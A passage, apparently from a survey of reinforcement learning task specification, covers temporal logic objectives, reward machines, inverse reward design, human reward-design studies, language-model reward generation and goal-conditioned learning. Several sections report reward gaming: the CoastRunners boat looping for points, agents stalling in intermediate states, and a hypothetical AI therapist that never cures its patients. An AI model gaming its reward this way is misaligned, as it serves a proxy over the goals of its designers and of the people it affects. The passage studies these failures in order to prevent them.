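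A formula is true or false of a whole run, and the agent should maximize the probability that it is true. For "no contact until the goal", that probability is 0 if the robot squeezes past the table and 1 − p if it takes the detour, so the formula gives the right choice whatever p is. To apply the formula in a new building, the designer needs only a labelling function, which specifies which statements are true in each state. This function must identify contact and the goal, but it does not depend on the chance of slipping.

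### Why some formulas cannot be learned

A small error about the environment can change the probability that a formula is true from 1 to 0. Suppose one action keeps the robot in a good state with probability 1, and another does so with probability 0.9999. The second action has about a 90% chance of never failing in 1,000 attempts, so the two will usually look the same. But "always good" is true with probability 1 under the first action and 0 under the second, because the second is bound to fail eventually. However many attempts the robot makes, the second action's probability could be close enough to 1 to hide the difference.

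Discounted rewards are much less sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in the good state, and no reward after a failure, the first action is worth 10 and the second about 9.99. A sufficiently accurate model gives nearly optimal policies for discounted rewards, as in reward-free exploration, but this is not guaranteed for LTL objectives.

Yang and colleagues proved that LTL tasks can be learned with guarantees only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Good for the next two steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" does not. In their example, a robot is in one of two buildings and can press either of two buttons. In the first building, the first button opens the way to the goal with probability p, the second leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other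 building, the buttons are swapped. If p is one in a billion, a million presses have about a 0.1% chance of any effect, and until something happens the robot can only guess which button is right. With a discounted goal reward and γ = 0.9, even the right button would have an expected value of only about nine billionths, so a wrong guess would barely reduce the expected reward. Discounting makes the problem learnable because very distant success adds almost nothing to the total.

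The same obstacle arises when checking a finished policy. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to prove from samples that a given policy is certain to reach a target. The proof assigns each state a number that falls, on average, by at least a fixed amount per step until the policy reaches the target. The expected number of remaining steps is one such number. But if the only transition into the target has probability one in a million, a learner needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The probability could be smaller still, so no number of samples based only on the size of the environment is always enough.

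This obstacle disappears if the learner is given a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. For example, if any possible failure is known to have a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 attempts without a failure justify 95% confidence that failure is impossible. Akshay and colleagues proved that a learner with such a bound can learn valid certificates. In their experiments, certificates from a learned model often remained valid in the real environment even when the model was less accurate than the theorem requires.

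### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues change the logic instead. In their geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), every time operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. "Always good" then means that the state remains good until the operator expires. With an expiry probability of 0.1, an action that keeps the robot in a good state with probability 0.9999 succeeds with probability

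0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.999

instead of 0. A small error in the estimated transitions now causes only a small error in the probability of success, much as it does with discounted rewards.

On the slippery floor, the formula "no contact until the goal" fails if the robot touches something or the operator expires before the robot reaches the goal. So squeezing past always fails, and the detour is best for every p below 1. One sentence in the paper names squeezing past instead, but the paper's definitions imply the detour. A program converts the formula into a small MDP and combines it with the environment. A run ends with a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula and no reward if it violates it.

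In one of the paper's demonstrations, a robot on a 25-square grid must reach red without touching blue, and then reach green. The added memory increases the number of states from 25 to 98. A blue wall partly separates red from green. The best policy goes around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because blue is forbidden only until the robot reaches red. A designer would have trouble expressing this by simply rewarding both colours, because the robot might stop at either one.

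The designer still has to choose the expiry probability, and the right choice can depend on the environment. Suppose a ten-step route has a 5% risk of contact and a twenty-step route has none. If the operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the short route succeeds with probability 0.86 and the long one with probability 0.82. With an expiry probability of 0.001, the figures are 0.94 and 0.98, so the long route is better. GLTL removes the need to balance a penalty against the goal reward, but it still favors speed.

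Other translations of logic into reward have their own distortions. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) scores a finite run by how far it is from violating or satisfying the formula. For "eventually below 10", a run through 11 and then 5 has margins of −1 and 5, so it scores 5, the larger of the two. For "always", the score is the smallest margin. In simulated trials with a robot arm, these scores led to faster learning than hand-written rewards did. However, a policy that scores 5 in half its runs and −1 in the other half averages 2, which is higher than the average of a policy that always scores 1, even though the first policy violates the formula half the time.

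Many later methods convert the formula into an automaton, similar to a reward machine, and reward the agent for making the right transitions. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reports that researchers found counterexamples to the first such translation, and that later translations match the original formula only in a limit their parameters can never reach.

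### Reward machines and the need for labels

For the slippery floor, a reward machine needs only three internal states: "clean", "touched" and "finished". It starts in "clean", and any contact moves it to "touched". Reaching the goal moves it to "finished" and gives a reward of 1 if the machine was in "clean" or 0 if it was in "touched". The same machine works in every building because it responds to labels such as "contact" and "goal" instead of positions on a map. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express any task that LTL can express over finite runs. In one of its examples, the robot must reach a red triangle, then a green object and then a blue object that is not a triangle.

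The labels have to be reliable. If a sensor falsely reports contact on 1% of steps, a robot that completes a 50-step run without contact has only about a 61% chance of receiving its reward, because one false report permanently moves the reward machine to "touched". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) develops methods for learning and running reward machines when labels are noisy. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes the reward machines, and a model that can process images supplies the labels without extra training. This removes the need to hand-write a labelling function for each new environment, but any mistakes the image model makes there will affect the reward.

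### Policies that carry out new formulas

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train a single policy to carry out formulas it has not seen before. They break each formula into subgoals, each with something to reach and things to avoid. They argue that penalties are ineffective when safety conflicts with progress, so their method treats avoidance as a constraint and learns a separate value function for the worst future violation from each state. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent switches to another way of satisfying the formula.

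Working on one subgoal at a time can be short-sighted. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested this in a simulated arena where all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Their policy receives the whole remaining sequence of subgoals. On three tasks that required planning ahead, it succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs, compared with 49% to 65% for Guo and colleagues' method, which was often faster when it succeeded.

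Jackermeier and colleagues trained the policy on sequences of at most two subgoals, and it still did well on tasks with up to twelve, though longer sequences were harder. In a simulated warehouse, most success rates were above 90%, including 95% on a task that required picking up a crate and not putting it down before reaching a particular region. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses automata whose states carry more information about the remaining task, and reports success on complex formulas that earlier methods failed on. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) applies the idea to simulated robot manipulation. The robot learns basic behaviours from demonstrations and combines them to follow formulas that never appeared as complete tasks in training.

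These methods mainly address new tasks. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) also allows the environment to change. Its method uses an approximate simulator to train a library of small neural networks before the task's formula, the workspace or the robot's exact dynamics are known. Once these are known, a planner builds a finite MDP in which each network corresponds to a transition, and selects the networks to use. This gives guarantees about satisfying the formula, but the planner first needs a model of the new environment.

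### Treating a written reward as evidence

All these remedies require the designer to state the task correctly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that the designer wrote the reward function with particular environments in mind and may have left something out. Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and never thinks of lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes her reward function literally, it may drive into it.

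The robot should therefore treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The method assumes that

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected return, measured by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. (Inferring a reward from someone's behaviour works similarly, but here the evidence is a reward function.) Since the training maps have no lava, intended rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for lava fit Alice's choice equally well, and the robot learns that her reward function gives it no information about lava.

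A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still fail to avoid it. If −10 and 10 are equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximizes the average will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the path with the highest reward in the worst case. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also avoided squares that looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to another, although the two sensors had always agreed in training.

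In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical measurements for each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward used the measurements directly. All methods did worse when her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as a target.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask her questions. Their method also has to solve planning problems during inference, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. It handles only rewards that are weighted sums of given features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this restriction and requires only that approximate Bayesian inference over the possible rewards is feasible.

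The robot can infer the intended reward only if it is among the rewards the robot considers. On the slippery floor with p = 0.3, a robot that considers only a fixed penalty per step of contact cannot infer the right reward, because no such penalty works. It would also have to consider rewards that depend on whether it has already touched something.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward function for each one, without trying to make them agree, and the robot infers a common reward function that would explain them all. This reduces the designer's work, but Abel and colleagues' theorem implies that for some tasks no common reward function exists.

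## Writing, inferring and generating a reward for each task

The designer of a new control task usually writes its reward function by hand. The designer chooses terms, such as speed, fuel use and collisions, and gives each one a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum. The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the terms or weights, and trains it again. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which an agent lands a small craft between two flags, the reward has eight terms, and their usual weights differ greatly in size.

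### How practitioners write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. To see how well people design rewards, the researchers also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve a small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its goal is to spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

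A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses this task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to express the task in at least one layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

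One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that eats gets 1 per step for about ten steps, until it becomes thirsty, and then loses 1 on each of the nine steps to the water. Its total is about 1 over 19 steps, and it will probably be thirsty again before it gets back to the food. An agent that stays at the water earns a little under 0.2 per step, or more than 3 in the same time. Like this participant, 83% set their rewards by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

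Trial and error can also fit the reward to the learning algorithm instead of the task. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order). A reward that worked in one project may therefore fail in another with the same task. These results come from a single small grid, but research on self-driving cars has similar problems.

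Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications. In 13 of them, the reward included terms for how the car drove, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than for the result of the trip. All eight research teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error.

The review includes a simple test that needs no training. It compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

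The other two passed this test but still tolerated far too much risk. To see how to measure this, suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A car that crashes on a fraction q of its trips averages 10 − 60q, so driving beats staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even point for all nine reward functions and compared it with American accident statistics. None required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

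A designer might defend a small penalty for crashing by arguing that an untrained agent crashes often, so a large penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. The proper value can also vary. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

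### Checking a reward before training

Comparisons like the one between the parked car and the crash can also be used to score a reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask an expert to rank some possible outcomes, then count how many pairs the reward function puts in the same order. In the earlier example, the returns were 10 for success, 0 for the parked car and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise would have an average return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rank it below. The other five pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

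Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger and thirst problem, both with and without this score. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Choosing weights from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights in Lunar Lander. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% otherwise. The size of this benefit is very uncertain because the two groups had only six and five people. Tuning also remained slow, as each person made an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

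*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) replaces the adjustments with questions. For a route planner, the designer first lists aims such as "avoid traffic" and "avoid tolls" and asks why each one matters, which leads to the more basic aims of saving time and money. The designer then finds something measurable for each, such as minutes and dollars, and the method derives the weights from answers to questions about imaginary trips. If a passenger would pay $3 to save ten minutes, a minute must be worth at least 30 cents. Each further question roughly halves the remaining range of weights. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of terms and only slowly with the precision required.

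The method produces a range of weights that fit every answer, not a single set. One mistaken answer can permanently exclude the correct weights. The method also needs new terms and answers whenever the task changes.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

A well-known failure of a reward function comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020)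 explains the case as reward shaping that changed the best policy. The points for hitting targets were meant to help the agent learn to finish the race, but the agent pursued the targets instead.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. The agent begins in a start state, and each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of moving to a middle state, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the start. The agent tries to maximize its average reward per step, without discounting.

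Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends one step in the middle and one at the goal for about every 100 steps at the start. It therefore earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Staying in the middle forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The middle state is a poor place to be but a very good place to have reached, because the goal is only one step away. Its value is almost as high as the goal's. Now suppose the designer's reward function is 97% true reward and 3% value:

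| State | True reward | Value, relative to the start | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

With the mixed reward, staying in the middle earns 1.9 per step, while going on to the goal earns an average of only 1.0. The best policy under the mixed reward is therefore to stay in the middle forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

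If the reward at the start is 0, staying in the middle is the best policy whenever the reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 in this example. A reward of less than 1% of the goal's can therefore be enough to make staying in the middle the best policy. If the agent could leave the start with probability 0.5 instead of 0.01, the reward in the middle would have to exceed 33. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst outcome when M is large enough and ε small enough.

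They conclude from this example that a small confusion is likely to do great harm when two conditions hold. First, the agent cannot often visit some highly rewarding state. Second, it can often visit another state that is valuable because of where it leads, but whose true reward is well below average. The boat race loosely fits this pattern, since a boat can finish only once per race but can hit targets repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because staying in a promising state earns nothing extra over a whole run.

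### Inferring the reward from behaviour

OpenAI suggested that the boat could have learned from demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. One way to use demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy for a given reward function, while an inverse one looks for a reward function that would make someone's behaviour the best policy.

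The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose somebody shows the three-room robot the policy "always right", with γ = 0.9. If the rewards in the rooms are r(A), r(B) and r(C), the values under this policy are:

V(C) = 10 r(C)

V(B) = r(B) + 9 r(C)

V(A) = r(A) + 0.9 r(B) + 8.1 r(C)

Going right is best in C if V(C) is at least V(B), and it is best in A if V(B) is at least V(A). These requirements simplify to two conditions, which also make right the best move in B:

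r(B) ≤ r(C)

r(A) ≤ 0.1 r(B) + 0.9 r(C)

For rooms A, B and C, rewards of (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) all meet both conditions. Equal rewards in all three rooms also meet them, because they make every policy optimal.

These differences matter when the environment changes. If somebody locks the door to C, the robot gets the most reward by staying in B if the rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1, and by staying in A if they are 0.5, 0 and 1. If they are 0, 0 and 1, A and B are equally good.

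An algorithm therefore needs another way to choose among the rewards that fit. One of Ng and Russell's ideas was to choose the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin. In the three rooms, this total is proportional to 3.8 r(C) − 1.8 r(B) − 2 r(A). If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, it is largest when A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0 and 1. That is a sensible guess, but the algorithm would also make it if the demonstrator's real rewards were 0, 0.9 and 1. Watching the same person with the door to C locked would distinguish the two cases. Other methods assume that people make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so the frequency of each mistake gives some information about how much reward it loses.

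Inferring a reward from someone's choices can also confuse means with ends. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone does not show whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. An assistant would be right to cook more vegetables in the first case, but should look for healthier ice cream in the second.

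People can also compare two runs instead of demonstrating a good one. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring a run rises with its return:

P(first run preferred) = exp(G₁) / [ exp(G₁) + exp(G₂) ]

For instance, if the returns of two runs differ by 2, a person should prefer the better run 88% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, an expert compared 148 pairs of video clips for Lunar Lander alone. On Lunar Lander and two other standard tasks, reward models trained on such comparisons with the researchers' own method did at least as well as those trained with the usual method. In the driving game Gran Turismo 7, the models trained with the researchers' method also captured different preferred driving styles more distinctly.

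The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, but they probably also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, then with enough data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward would stay in the middle forever. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key it needed to finish the level. They also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist would earn the most reward by never moving on to the longer exercises that lead to a cure.

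Each new task requires new demonstrations or comparisons. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, say that collecting this data for physical robots is prohibitively expensive and that the learned reward is often a neural network that is hard to inspect. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests using rewards learned this way as aids to learning rather than as specifications for an agent to optimize, because a stand-in for the true reward is safe to optimize only if it meets very demanding conditions.

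### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can do the trial and error itself. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a short description of a task and the simulator's source code without the reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions as computer programs. The system trained an agent with each one and scored the agents with a separate measure of success. It then sent the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each term of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, or 80 training runs, and *Eureka* repeated the search five times for each task.

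The summary is useful because a score alone doesn't show which term is causing the problem. For a robot hand turning an object, for example, GPT-4 made the reward for the right orientation more sharply peaked, replaced the formula for the distance between the fingertips and the object, and added a penalty for turning too fast.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, the generated rewards led to better results than rewards written by the researchers who had built the environments. The average improvement was 52% on a normalized scale. The learning algorithm's settings should have favoured the human rewards because they suited them, but Eureka could choose from hundreds of candidate rewards. With training that gradually became harder, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which nobody had managed with a human-written reward.

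Eureka relies on the designer to supply the measure of success that scores the trained agents. For the 20 two-handed tasks in the test, this measure is a program that returns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if not. The language model searches for a reward that is easier to learn from than this measure. If the measure is wrong, a better search makes the result worse. With the CoastRunners score as the measure, for example, Eureka would favour reward functions that send the boat to the lagoon. For a new task, the designer also has to provide a description and a simulator whose code exposes the relevant quantities, such as the position of each fingertip.

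Later systems search more efficiently. Eureka passes on only the best reward function from the latest round, so it can lose a better one from an earlier round. Chang and colleagues keep the five best found so far and give the language model three separate jobs: proposing unfamiliar ideas, making the current best reward more stable, and combining two good ones. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and explores the most promising branches.

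Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six robot tasks, with the language model Qwen3-Max writing all the rewards. On their scale, 0 is the result with only a signal for success and 1 is the result with the human reward. Eureka averaged 1.46, RF-Agent 2.15 and their own method 2.49. Much of the difference comes from one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm, where the human reward does so badly that a perfect result counts as 8.1. Without this task, Eureka averages 1.13 and the new method 1.36, a much smaller improvement.

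Many systems still need substantial help from the designer. Text2Reward, which matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), refines its rewards with human feedback. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, starts from a task description, performance measures, constraints and a simple first reward that gives a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. By contrast, in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a Eureka-style system built on GPT-6 Astra writes the simulated environment and the program that evaluates success before it searches for a reward. The designer no longer has to write the measure of success but still has to check that the system's version measures the right thing.

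Training also takes time. *MLREF* (2026) allows Eureka and RF-Agent 80 training runs each per task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having a language model revise the robot's control program after each trial, without reinforcement learning. Adapting to a new task is then much faster and cheaper, but the results are worse on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

### Learning which rewards help

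The searches above mostly start from scratch with every task. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) instead uses experience with earlier tasks to choose a helpful reward for the next one. The method is tested on an agent in a small maze with food that moves around and a shelter that sometimes breaks. Each task's reward gives a bonus for eating and a penalty for every step with a broken shelter. The agent knows the maze but can plan only two steps ahead, so it often cannot plan a route to the food.

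To make up for this, the agent plans with the task's reward plus a second term for visiting places it has not been to recently. It adjusts the weight of this term during the task, but only the task's reward counts towards its score. After each task, the agent records the task's reward and the weight it settled on. It learns from these records to predict a good starting weight for any new combination of eating bonus and shelter penalty. The predicted weight is positive when food matters most, so the agent explores, and negative when the shelter matters most, so it stays close to familiar places.

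Guo, Singh and Lewis ran 100 sequences of 200 tasks, with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps. The agent that predicted its starting weight did best at all three lengths, and the ordinary planner did worst. Its advantage over an agent that learned a new weight for every task was largest when tasks were short, because there was less time to adjust the weight. The method also did best in a simulated computer network, whether the tasks differed in their rewards, their transitions or both.

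The designer still has to supply the true reward for each task, and the tasks have to be similar enough that earlier ones are informative about later ones. An agent that could plan without limit would not benefit, because it could follow the true reward directly.

### Scoring images against an instruction

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can provide a reward without access to a simulator's code. The simplest method converts the camera image and a written instruction into two lists of numbers and uses the similarity between the two lists as the reward. In 2023, Juan Rocamonde and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. They trained a simulated humanoid to kneel and to sit in the lotus position, using one sentence to describe each pose. Other methods show the model two images, ask which is closer to the instruction,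 and fit a reward function to the answers.

*Grounded World Model* showed that similarity to a sentence can be a useful guide for a planner even when the instruction is new. But that planner only has to rank a limited set of plans. An agent that trains on a similarity score has far more chances to find images that score well for the wrong reason, such as one where the gripper hides the cup it was supposed to move.

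If the score is given as a reward at every step, the agent can collect more reward by stopping at an intermediate step than by finishing the task. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", and the run ends when the cup is there. An image of the finished task scores 1, and an image of the gripper holding the cup beside the shelf scores 0.8. With γ = 0.9, putting the cup down gives a return of 1, while holding it there forever gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The designer can avoid this by using the score only as a potential for shaping and adding a separate reward for finishing, but that requires a reliable way to tell when the task is done.

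For each new task, the designer has to supply an instruction and a camera view that shows whatever matters to the task. A single picture of a cup on a shelf does not show whether the robot dropped it on the way or how hard it squeezed, so an instruction to handle the cup gently also needs video or a touch sensor. Writing a new instruction takes seconds, but if the policy receives only the camera image, the agent has to train again before it can follow the instruction.

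## Making the goal an input to the policy

An agent can take on a new task without retraining if its policy receives the task as an input. In the most common version, every task is to reach some goal g, and the policy chooses an action based on the current state s and the goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces goal-conditioned policies to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. The goal is usually a state or part of one, although *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that it can be a phrase in natural language.

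### Nine pairs instead of three rooms

The designer replaces each state s with the pair (s, g), where g is the goal. An action changes s with the same probabilities as before and does not change g. One reward function R(s, g) covers every goal. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the agent reaches a state that satisfies g and 0 otherwise.

The three-room robot now has nine pairs. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in the goal room and 0 for every other step. Solving this single MDP gives one policy for all three goals, shown here with the optimal values for γ = 0.9:

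| Goal | Robot in A | Robot in B | Robot in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, 10 | left, 9 | left, 8.1 |
| B | right, 4.74 | either, 5.26 | left, 4.74 |
| C | right, 8.1 | right, 9 | right, 10 |

Each row is the old three-state MDP with its own reward function, so R is three reward functions written as one. To send the robot to A instead of C, the designer changes g, and the robot uses a different row of the table. The designer doesn't have to write a new reward function or retrain the robot, because the task is now part of the state.

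Making the goal an input increases the number of cases the policy must handle. If any state can be a goal, the monster game's 250 states become 62,500 state-goal pairs, and backgammon's 10²⁰ positions become 10⁴⁰ pairs. Designers often use a smaller set of goals that describe only part of the state, such as the robot's position but not its speed.

They also have to decide what happens when the agent reaches the goal. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) give a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the goal and then end the run. If transitions are deterministic, the optimal value is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route. Going from A to C takes two steps, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.81. Because the run ends at the goal, the robot no longer has to keep leaving and re-entering B to collect reward there, and learning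 the values amounts to learning distances.

### Values for goals the agent has not tried

A table with a separate entry for every pair of state and goal is no use for a goal the agent has never pursued. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaces the table with a single function V(s, g) that generalizes over both states and goals. The paper's technique splits the observed values into one list of numbers for each state and another for each goal, then learns to produce each list from its state or goal.

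A long row of numbered rooms shows why this can work. If the goal is to the robot's right, the value of going from room s to room g is 0.9^(g − s), which equals 0.9^(−s) × 0.9^g, so one number for the state and one for the goal are enough to calculate it. The robot can learn the number for room 10 from trips to other goals and the number for goal 15 from trips that began elsewhere. It can then multiply them to get 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for a trip it has never made. The pattern is less simple in real environments, but Schaul and colleagues showed that their function could generalize to goals it had not been trained on.

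### Learning from runs that fail

An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it rarely receives any reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having the agent store its steps twice after each run, once with the original goal and once with a goal that it did reach.

Suppose the robot starts in A with goal C, a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.5. Entering the goal room gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The robot has time for two steps:

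1. It goes left, hits the wall and stays in A. The reward is 0.
2. It goes right and enters B. The reward is 0, and time runs out.

With goal C, the table stays at zero, but the agent can still use the run to learn how to reach B, where the run ended. It relabels both steps with goal B and recomputes the rewards. The first step still earns 0, but the second earns 1, so the value of going right from A with goal B rises to 0.5. If the agent then replays the first step, the value of going left rises to only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

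In its next run, the robot starts in B with goal A but goes right, to C. Relabelling this step with goal C raises the value of going right in B to 0.5. The robot can then replay the earlier step from A to B with its original goal, C, which raises the value of going right in A to 0.225. The robot has now learned how to get from A to C, although neither run covered the whole route.

Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions lead to. It requires a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can use experience from a different policy. The designer also needs a rule for finding a goal that a given state satisfies, and a reward that a program can recompute for any goal.

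Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row and the agent has to match a target pattern. Without relabelling, a standard neural-network version of Q-learning could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved the puzzle at 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ patterns.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at its target. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it, although half the training runs for lifting began with the box already in the gripper. When the reward was based on the distance to the target, the algorithm failed both with and without relabelling. In some of these experiments the arm learned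 not to touch the box, since a clumsy push would reduce its reward. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, even when the designer cared about only one.

### Learning without a written reward

Relabelling still needs a program that computes the reward. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that doesn't. It trains a neural network, the critic, to distinguish positive examples from negative ones, each consisting of a state, an action and a possible future state. In positive examples, the future state comes from later in the same run, and the probability of choosing a given delay is multiplied by γ for each extra step. In negative examples, the future state comes from a randomly chosen run.

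The best possible critic gives each example the score

log [ p(g|s, a) / p(g) ]

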